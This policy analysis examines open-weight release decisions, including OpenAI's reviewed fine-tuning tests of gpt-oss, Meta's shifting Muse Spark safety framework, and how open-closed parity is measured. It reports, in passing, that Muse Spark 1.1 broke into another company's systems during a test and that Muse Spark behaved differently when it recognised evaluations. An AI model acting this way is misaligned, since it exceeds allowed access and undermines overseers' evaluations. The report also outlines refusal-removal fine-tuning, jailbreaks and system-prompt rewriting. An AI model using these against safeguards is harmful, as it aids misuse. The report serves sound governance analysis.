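OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, related to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

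OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data closer to the skill that ProtocolQA measures, updated an old virology test, and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that models could not have seen online. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

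OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI expected this to add little to the partial experiments it had already run. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that removing it would leave a major gap. The third was to compare the refusals of open and closed models. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that made up most of the tests.

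The published counts are slightly inconsistent. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. The other reviewers made the remaining 5, so at most 11 could be urgent, not the published 12. OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for High, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR classed as only partly addressed.

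METR asked OpenAI to state what would make a model High and to justify the answer. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested a workable compromise, in which a developer gives its thresholds to outside reviewers before running the tests. This would set the thresholds in advance without requiring the developer to publish anything sensitive.

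### What the reviewers could certify

METR could vouch for the design of the test and for OpenAI's response to its most urgent recommendations, five of which it counted as fully implemented. It could not vouch for the scores in the same way, because its account mentions transcripts from o4-mini but, for gpt-oss, only the published paper. Reviewers can notice an outdated test or training data that misses an important skill by reading the method, but they have to repeat the work or inspect its records to find out whether the training stopped too early or whether the reported scores are right.

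*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why OpenAI asked for a review instead of an independent attempt to retrain the model. According to the company, few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to run such large experiments, so an independent attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case. This is a reasonable argument against asking a small non-profit to retrain the model from the beginning, but a weaker one against giving reviewers more access. SecureBio, for example, tested the copy that OpenAI had retrained, so it could confirm how that copy performed, though not whether OpenAI could have made a more dangerous one.

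OpenAI could have narrowed that gap without asking anyone to repeat the whole experiment. Reviewers working on OpenAI's machines might have examined the training records, chosen some of the test questions themselves, and briefly continued the training to see whether the scores were still rising. They would also have needed to check the final weights, because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which they described as similar in capability to the released one, and did not retrain gpt-oss-20b.

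None of the reviewers could stop the release. OpenAI passed METR's recommendations to its researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, and was free to reject any of them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, objects that OpenAI decided by its own internal framework, against a "moving target" and without external oversight. The article is right about oversight, since the outside reviewers only gave advice. But OpenAI disclosed more than its competitors. The same article notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

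The reviewers were also not entirely free to report what they saw. OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all of them regardless of the result, and some decline. METR published its account on 23 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights, so on release day the public had only OpenAI's description of the review.

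METR stated that OpenAI's check did not alter its conclusions, but METR did make one material edit. Its discussion of the criteria for High had referred to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. The public therefore cannot learn what changed between the two versions on the point where METR was least satisfied.

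### Better retraining after the release

Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of gpt-oss versions without refusals appeared after the release. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because Wallace and colleagues had assumed that attackers would remove the refusals. Their finding would be in doubt if someone retrained gpt-oss and got much higher scores than theirs.

They had listed several reasons this might happen. Their training data was fairly small and left out important skills, their tools were simple, and an attacker might restore some of the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. For cybersecurity they trained on 264 challenges, none of which involved a previously unknown flaw in real software.

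A year later, a much smaller team got considerably more out of extra training. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team of seven trained three open-weight models on 164,269 recorded attempts at a wide range of security tasks. The models improved on their starting versions by an average of 23.76 per cent on CyberGym, a test built from vulnerabilities in real software. This shows that OpenAI's small gain was not a general limit on what retraining can achieve in cybersecurity, and that the necessary expertise is no longer confined to the largest companies, although an average across three models can't show what the same training would do to gpt-oss.

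Biology and chemistry raise the same concern. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, for example, reports that a different kind of retraining made older open models substantially better at dangerous chemistry tasks.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that defences that developers build into weights to resist malicious fine-tuning erode when the fine-tuning continues. A certifier who reads that a model "resisted" fine-tuning therefore needs to know how much fine-tuning the developer tried.

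The type of attacker a developer imagines also limits what its test can establish. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, under six headings that include technical skill, money and time. METR describes a case that OpenAI's assumptions excluded, in which a biology start-up with greater resources might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publish the improved weights. An attacker could download those weights without needing the start-up's expertise or budget.

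Outsiders can now run some of these tests themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software that measures how much more dangerous an open model becomes without its safeguards. Across models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, they found that the difference grew with model size. But most outsiders get the weights only on release, so a bad result can influence only the developer's next release decision.

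None of these studies shows that retrained gpt-oss has reached High, but OpenAI's absolute claim becomes less secure as retraining methods improve. As stronger open models appear, attackers have less reason to start with gpt-oss, which makes the relative claim more secure.

This makes the relative claim the easier and more dangerous one for a developer to rely on when opening a new model. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated its hosted model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. Once one does, another developer could publish an equally dangerous model and correctly report that it added little to what was already available.

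## Meta's Muse Spark: the company judges its own condition

OpenAI described its tests on the day it released gpt-oss. Fourteen months later, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta announced that the model had passed the company's safety thresholds, pointed readers to a model card for the results, and promised to publish the full evaluation report later.

### From a closed launch to an open release

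Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 inside its assistant, Meta AI, and kept the weights private. It had published the weights of its Llama models for years. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that safety checks had shown the model was unsuitable for open release.

Further closed versions followed. In June, Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) that the original safeguards were still adequate for a version called Contemplating. Muse Spark 1.1, which broke into another company's systems during a test, was also available to outside developers through an API, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

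On 10 August Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, saying that the company would soon open some models again. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that Meta was opening a model called Muse Glimmer and would publish the weights of "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Meta released version 1.3 on 2 September, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would open that version. Meta released another model, Muse Wonder, on about 12 October. Three days later, 66 days after the promise, it published the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open.

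Meta never announced a successor condition, although the release looks like the result of one because Meta had newer models by then. Its August promise gave a rough date and did not mention a replacement. Such a condition would also have required Meta to open the original model and version 1.1, which the promise left out, and would have settled the question about version 1.3 that Meta declined to answer. In October, Meta instead cited the thresholds in its safety framework as the condition.

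### The thresholds and the people who apply them

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version of 7 April 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. For each area, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them, such as a small group with little training carrying out complex laboratory work. Meta then assigns the model one of three risk levels, based on what it could do without safeguards.

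A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not contribute substantially to any of the scenarios. It is "high" if releasing it could contribute substantially to one. It is "critical" if further development alone could do so, or if release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta has no way to reduce that risk. Meta may release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower.

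Most of this depends on the phrase "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as "a material factor in a given outcome". Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is a material factor. The framework is more exact about cybersecurity. If a model solves fewer than 75 per cent of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats it as high-risk and holds back the release until it has run harder tests. One complete break-in to a realistic corporate network, without setting off an alarm, would confirm the high rating.

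The framework gives an example of a pass mark for biology. A model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons. The threshold falls to 40 per cent when the prompts include common jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

For an open release, Meta also has to consider attackers who can retrain the model, and it has to run a worst-case fine-tuning test much like OpenAI's. But Meta keeps no fixed list of tests and chooses them for each model, so an outsider can't work out in advance what a particular model will have to pass.

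The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also has to approve each deployment. As Chief AI Officer, Wang both runs the division that builds the models and decides whether they are safe enough to release. Employees who think Meta has broken its own rules can report it anonymously. Those reports go to an internal governance team, but also to Wang and the director.

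### A framework that changes between releases

Meta published the first version of the framework in February 2025. Meta lists the main changes in a log at the end of the second version:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |
| Main standard for the two upper levels | "Uniquely enable" | "Substantially contribute to" |

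Meta replaced its "Do not release" rule the day before it launched Muse Spark, a model it rated high-risk before safeguards. As the last row of the table shows, Meta also changed the high-risk standard from models that could "uniquely enable" an attack to those that could substantially contribute to one, which is a much larger group. In Meta's own tests, an open-weight model from another developer did almost as well as Muse Spark on dangerous tasks, so Muse Spark might not have counted as high-risk under the old standard, even though the timing makes it look as if Meta loosened a rule that was about to apply. The revised framework puts more models in the upper levels and allows more of them to be released.

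In October, Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had evaluated the model under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a new name for its April framework. Meta neither quotes the thresholds in the announcement nor mentions whether they had changed since April, and the new name alone doesn't show that they had. Because Meta may no longer have been applying the April wording, anyone assessing the October claim has to start with the change log, where the April rules require Meta to publish a justification for every modification.

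Meta could have prevented this uncertainty in August by naming the version of the framework that Muse Spark 1.2 would have to satisfy. Without a fixed version, a developer can rewrite its criteria between the promise and the release to ensure that it meets them.

### What Meta found in April

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. Where refusals would have distorted the results, the testers used a "helpful-only" copy of the model, which had not been trained to decline harmful requests.

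Muse Spark scored well above human experts on questions about practical virology. Such knowledge has many legitimate uses, so Meta also worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks that would normally delay someone planning a chemical or biological attack. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned half the points and "likely enabling" if it earned 70 per cent.

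| Tasks | Muse Spark, half marks or better | Best open-weight model, half marks or better |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| All | 30 of 44 | 29 of 44 |

These scores are rough. The models worked without the internet or any other tools, so Meta described the results as a lower bound. Experts disagreed about how to design and score the tasks. The open-weight model in the last column, which Meta did not name, also graded all the models' answers, including its own. A separate group of consultants read a sample of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta concluded that the model was high-risk without safeguards.

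Meta rated it moderate or lower with safeguards in place. The assistant refused 98 per cent of the BioTIER prompts, and at least 92 per cent under each of five standard jailbreaks, far above the framework's example thresholds of 80 and 40 per cent. Those jailbreaks were fixed templates. The underlying model was weaker against attackers who adapted their requests over several turns, and such attacks succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time on a general test of forbidden content. Meta also had systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and others that tracked each user's behaviour over a long period.

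Muse Spark completed none of ten simulated cyberattacks that required moving through several machines, so Meta rated its cybersecurity risk moderate or lower on ability alone. The original model's overall rating therefore depended on the chemical and biological safeguards.

Meta did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model to cause harm, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". It also postponed its full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group develop a new kind of biological weapon, partly because the model had no API yet. Both choices made sense for a hosted assistant, but because of them the April rating provides very little information about an open release. Meta promised additional reports if it deployed the model in a substantially different way.

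### Which safeguards survive publication

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes protections at three stages: filtering the training data, training the model to behave safely, and adding guardrails to the product. Meta also monitors live traffic. Some of these protections hold up much better than others once users have the weights.

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
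|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Still has an effect, but further training can restore missing knowledge |
| Training to refuse | Still works at first, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Filters around the model | Each host or user decides whether to run them |
| Detecting misuse and blocking accounts | Impossible when people run their own copies |
| Tracking users over time | Impossible when people run their own copies |

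Data filtering is the longest-lasting safeguard, but it can't explain why Muse Spark's risk level fell from high to moderate. The helpful-only copy differed from the released model in its later training, so it was presumably trained on the same filtered data, and Meta still found it high-risk.

The refusals remain, but Meta's own testers showed that they can do little to stop someone who controls the model. Even the helpful-only copy declined some of the 44 tasks, so the testers rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, to set out a different safety policy. Refusals fell to a manageable level, and the answers did not seem to get worse. Meta writes the system prompt for its own assistant, but anyone who runs a model with open weights can make the same change.

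Users can also retrain the model. PyTorch, the software that many developers use to build AI models, added tools on the day of the release for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers (*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Users can use the same tools to train the model to stop refusing requests.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and, according to Meta, runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Retraining it takes much more hardware, but one well-equipped group could do it and share the result, as in METR's example of the biology start-up.

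Meta gave the open version "additional safety post-training" because of these risks. This might help against casual misuse, but it is a doubtful defence against determined attackers, who could use the fine-tuning attacks that Casper and colleagues describe.

### What "met the thresholds" could mean

In October Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Several quite different findings would fit that sentence.

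Meta may have found that the open version is less capable in chemistry and biology than the original Muse Spark, and that it stays below the high level even after hostile retraining. This would be the most reassuring explanation, but a little surprising for a newer model that Meta advertises as the most capable American open-weight model, unless the company deliberately removed dangerous knowledge from it.

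Or Meta may have found that the extra safety training withstands retraining. That would be an important research result, and other developers would want to see how Meta achieved it.

Meta may instead have reasoned that people could already get the same help from other open models. The table of 44 tasks would support this, since the best open-weight model was only one task behind. But the April framework largely rules out this argument because it defines catastrophic outcomes as things that people could not do without general-purpose AI. Under that definition, having another dangerous AI model available would not lower a model's rating. If Meta relied on this comparison, it probably had to change the framework first.

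Each explanation calls for different evidence. An outsider would need to know how Meta rated the model before safeguards, what it scored after Meta retrained it for harmful tasks, how much retraining Meta tried, and what score would have stopped the release. The announcement gives none of these and refers readers to the model card. Its only general statement about the results is that they "demonstrate strong safeguards" across the risks measured. Meta had used the same words in April about a model whose weights nobody outside the company had.

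The announcement also names no outside tester. In April Meta had credited several organisations with helping on biological and chemical risks, among them SecureBio, one of OpenAI's reviewers for gpt-oss. It also reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Outsiders who can publish such findings are most useful before an open release, but the US government's review of new models excludes open ones.

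### Publishing the evidence after the weights

Meta probably did not break its April rules by releasing the weights before the evidence. It had committed to publishing a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and to updating an existing report "promptly" when circumstances changed. Its example of such a change was a move from closed deployment to open release. Neither commitment requires Meta to publish the evidence before it releases the weights.

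The order matters much less for a hosted model. Before the April launch, an outside team found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant. If a reader of the April report had found another, Meta could have fixed that too. Meta has no such control over Muse Spark Open. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a converted copy that another company hosts for people to run on their own machines.

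Readers do find mistakes. Meta writes in its April report that Muse Spark scored at least half marks on 53 per cent of the biological tasks, but the report's chart shows 8 of 16, or 50 per cent. This error does not affect the rating, but a similar one in a score close to a threshold could.

Publishing the report late also affects the people who write it. If they find a worrying result before the release, they can recommend a delay. After the release, they have to tell their employer that it has made a mistake it can't undo, and the employer decides what to redact. Meta's staff may well be honest enough to do this, but a company that wants outsiders to believe its report would do better not to put them in that position.

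The alternative is to publish the report without the details that would help an attacker, then wait a month for comments before releasing the weights. With the same illustrative harms as before (100 units for a wrongful release, 1 for a month of needless delay), waiting is worthwhile if the comments have more than about a 1 per cent chance of preventing a wrongful release.

Zuckerberg would probably consider delay more harmful. In his August essay he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. The concern has some merit for open models, because developers who can't get an American model may build on a Chinese one instead. But Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's newest model, and Meta took more than nine weeks to keep its promise anyway. If the tests were finished early enough, Meta could have published the report during that time without delaying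 the release.

### A board that the founder controls

In the August essay, Zuckerberg also proposed taking the decision away from Wang and himself. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta was therefore "implementing a governance structure" in which its independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

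Having the board approve the criteria would be a real change. Under the April framework, Wang and the director confirm any new version themselves, and the board has only general oversight of compliance. If Meta's managers needed the board's agreement to change a threshold, they could no longer quietly adjust it to suit a model about to be released.

The second power is vaguer, because neither Zuckerberg's essay nor the Axios account says that the board must finish its review before a release, or that a negative review would stop one. A review done a month after the weights were released would still count. The directors would also depend on what managers chose to show them, unless they could hire their own evaluator.

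Zuckerberg gave no date for the new structure. Muse Spark Open, the main open release he had promised that day, was an obvious occasion to use it, but Meta attributed the October finding to its own evaluation and did not mention the board. The directors may have approved the renamed framework or reviewed the results in private, but nothing in the announcement indicates that they did.

Even a board with clear powers would have limited independence at Meta. Zuckerberg chairs the board and holds a majority of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. A director who blocked a release he wanted would need his support to be re-elected. In the essay, he acknowledged that Meta is "founder-controlled" and added that the heads of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases. That is a fair point about his competitors, but Meta's directors would still depend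 on him for their seats.

The directors would also know Zuckerberg's views. He wrote that misuse of biology and chemistry has rarely become a significant problem, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. But the weights would have been public for months or years by the time a harmful example involving Muse Spark Open emerged.

Meta already has a stronger arrangement for privacy. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion over its handling of users' data and required it to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. An outside assessor examines the privacy programme and reports to both the committee and the regulator. Meta could set up a similar committee for model releases, with its own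 evaluator and a vote published before any weights are released. But that committee would be voluntary, so Zuckerberg could dissolve it if it refused a release. The privacy committee is protected by a government order that Meta can't cancel.

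## Who can say that open models have caught up

Meta could apply its own thresholds without consulting anyone. A developer that promises to open a model once open models have caught up also makes a claim about other companies' models, which outsiders can test. Several organisations run such tests regularly, and in 2026 they reached very different conclusions about the same models.

### Kimi K3's first week

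Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Until then, outsiders could access the model only through that service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model handled real work.

Moonshot's own figures were the most flattering. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Only Fable 5 beat K3 on most of the benchmarks. It was 37 days old, so by these figures K3 was about five weeks behind.

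Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same nine tests on every major model, gave K3 a score of 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for Sol. It judged K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were seven and twelve weeks old. Results on single skills varied much more. The Decoder reported that K3 ranked first for web-page coding based on users' preferences, but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent.

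The two government institutes tested only K3's hacking ability and found it well behind the leading American models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent, but never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The best American models managed that for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

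Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine (Interconnects, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index, had calculated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, before K3 existed. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3's preliminary and unofficial score on that index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so by that measure K3 had not suddenly closed the gap.

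### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement is easier to see with two slightly older open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, because more organisations had time to test them. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with American models, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covered both open models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched each open model with the first closed model to get the same Artificial Analysis score.

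| Lag behind closed models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 months | Under 2 months (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, all areas | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | No separate estimate | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | 5 months, more on long attacks | 4 to 7 months |

Much of the difference comes from who chose the tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its technical report. CAISI committed to its set before it saw the results, and included non-public tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. One of these, PortBench, requires rewriting a program in another language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 because both models solved nearly every problem.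 An index with many easy tests will therefore show parity sooner than one with hard tests.

CAISI combines its results using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it is one half when ability equals difficulty. On the scale CAISI publishes, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

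Such a gap is also hard to express in months, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had ever measured. A four-month lag in June therefore did not mean that open models would match those two models by August, and UK AISI warned against reading its estimate as a forecast.

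### Access to the withheld model

A developer with a parity condition needs a comparison with the model it is withholding, but public rankings often omit that model. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, pointed out that the rankings in which K3 did well left out Anthropic's Mythos because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Epoch AI sometimes tests models before launch, and its data include pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, but it lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score.

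CAISI has made the comparison that a parity condition requires. In its July assessment, it tested Mythos Preview, then available only to selected organisations, alongside GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent to GLM-5.2's 21.4 on ExploitBench, and 80.1 to 41.7 on PortBench. However, the difference on graduate-level science questions was only 1.5 points, within the margin of error, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on one mathematics contest. A developer could have declared parity or denied it, depending on which of these results it chose.

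CAISI also tried to test both models fairly. It tested Mythos Preview without the outer layer of safety filters that might have hidden some of the model's ability. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

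Small differences in set-up still affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in this assessment and 24 per cent in the joint one two weeks later. UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not try to improve their performance. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to draw out more dangerous abilities, but neither institute did this with the open models. A certifier that underestimates open models will delay approval for too long. This is less dangerous than testing the withheld model with too little effort and approving its release too early.

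Biology is a larger omission. UK AISI's estimate and the joint K3 assessment cover only cyber. CAISI asks models sensitive biological questions, but it measures only whether they answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers are right. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would do badly on this test of safeguards, though it might be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI and Meta both had their closest calls in biology, and none of these comparisons could have been used to certify parity there.

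| Possible certifier | Access to a withheld model | Abilities compared | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Complete | Any it chooses | Wants to release, or to avoid releasing |
| Artificial Analysis | Usually none | General | Sells services to the industry |
| Epoch AI | Sometimes, before launch | General, with a separate cyber index | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath |
| CAISI | By agreement | General and cyber | Has a mandate to advance American AI |
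| UK AISI | By agreement | Cyber, in its published comparisons | Answers to the British government |

CAISI has the most obvious stake. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI described its role in securing American leadership in AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, so it would be awkward for CAISI to announce that those models had caught up. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model but still behind the American leaders, a result its political superiors would have hoped for. But the British institute used different tests and reached almost the same result as CAISI on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, so there is little sign that CAISI's mandate distorted its measurements.

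The clearest official finding of parity came in December 2026. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model, whose weights were released in November, matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks. This is close to the finding a certifier would have to make, but it covers only one kind of ability, and neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 was also no longer Anthropic's most capable model. If Anthropic had promised to open "our best model" at parity, this result would not have met the condition, but it might have if the promise had named Mythos 5.

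Noise can also make two models look equal when they aren't. In May, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5's score of 158.2 falls inside that range. An eager developer could call this a tie, but the result shows only that the measurement was too imprecise to rule out a tie.

### The wrong Llama on the leaderboard

Even a fair and precise test is no help if the tested model isn't the one released, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, which put it in second place. Meta published Maverick's weights the same weekend, but mentioned in the announcement that the score came from a different "experimental chat version". Readers soon noticed that this version gave longer, chattier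 answers full of emojis.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, and added the downloadable Maverick to the ranking, where it came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, later found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch. Trying many versions inflates the best score even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each have a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high.

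LMArena counted the votes correctly but still gave the public a misleading impression of the model they could download, because it had no way of knowing which version Meta planned to publish. Tests of a parity condition could mislead in the same way. Parity would seem closer than it is if a rival entered an enhanced version of its open model, or if the developer of the withheld model submitted a weakened version of its own.

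Testers can easily make sure they are evaluating the released version of an open model, because they can download the published files, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. This was not possible for K3's first results, since Moonshot had not yet published the weights. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, later described tests on a copy that Irregular ran itself. Testers also have to be careful with copies hosted by other companies, which may be less accurate than the original. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis started an index of how much of an open model's accuracy each hosting service preserves.

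For the withheld model, the certifier would have to record a fingerprint of the weights it tested and compare it with the files the developer eventually publishes. LMArena could have caught the substitution on the first day if Meta had been required to supply a fingerprint.

### Substitutes for some people and not others

Releasing a model is supposed to be safer once open models have caught up, because attackers already have something just as good. Commey examines that reasoning separately for well-resourced attackers, casual attackers and defenders. He counts another model as a substitute only for people who can use it, and only for a specified task. It might replace the withheld model for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole break-in. K3's results on ExploitBench and the simulated network suggest that this difference between tasks matters in practice.

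Releasing a model's weights adds capability only for people who still have no substitute for it. If a group finds substitutes at a constant average rate, λ, the share of the group without one after t years is e^−λt. On Commey's illustrative figures, 15 per cent of well-resourced attackers, 25 per cent of defenders and nearly all casual attackers would still have no substitute after two years.

A certifier that looks only at test scores would miss how much a release could add for people with little hardware. Suppose a developer is withholding a model that matches K3 on every test but runs on a single processor, as gpt-oss-120b does. The certifier could correctly declare that K3 has caught up with it. Releasing the model would add almost nothing for a government that can run K3 on 64 processors, but a good deal for someone with one rented machine. That person could already pay a hosting company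 to use K3, but the company could log the requests and close the account.

Commey's model includes a policy of giving selected defenders access to an AI model before the public. The head start is useful only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Anthropic tried the early-access part of this policy in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). To judge whether the head start had worked, a certifier would need to know how many of those vulnerabilities had been repaired, which no comparison of models can show.

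### When a rival's release loosens the rules

Some safety frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparable model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed this if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also had to conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

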